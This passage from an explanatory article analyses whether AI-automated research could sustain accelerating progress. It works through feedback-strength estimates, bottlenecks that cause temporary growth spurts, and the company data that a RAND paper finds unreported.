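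An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose, hypothetically, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The effect for those last four would then be ln(2)/4 = 0.17 per point, which is already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is growing. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

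Naam is more pessimistic about the strength of the feedback, and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Another calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' paper can give a similar answer. They show that the effect of capability on research effort should equal

γ × S,

where S is the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers, and γ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies. The available estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If S were 10%, the effect would be 0.015 to 0.03 and the whole product 0.10 to 0.20, which is 5 to 10 times too low. With γ at 0.3, S would have to exceed about half of all research spending for progress to sustain its own acceleration. However, nobody outside the companies knows S, and the estimates of γ rest on older models.

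Even above the threshold, acceleration can end if AI speeds up only one of two necessary steps. If each step uses half of the computing power, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total needed from 100 units to 55, and cutting that step's use to zero would only reduce the total to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think that acceleration is more likely at first in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as optimising code, than in the broader abilities on which most economic effects depend. Sandbox loops mostly measure narrow abilities, so they might detect an acceleration early but provide little evidence of whether it extends to broader ones.

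### The missing data

The uncertainty about these numbers comes partly from what companies do not publish. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, find no systematic reporting on three quantities:

- the share of AI research that companies have automated;
- the computing power that they devote to experiments directed by AI;
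- the extent to which better models result from ideas that AI produced.

The third would help most in judging whether a loop exists. A company can automate most of its coding while people still supply every idea that makes the next model better. The spending share S is also not public, although companies could calculate it from their own accounts.

The effect of capability on research effort is harder to measure. It would take an experiment like the one described earlier, but comparing researchers' work with an older and a newer model instead of their work with and without AI. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of the benefits of extra capability among the data they would most like to have.
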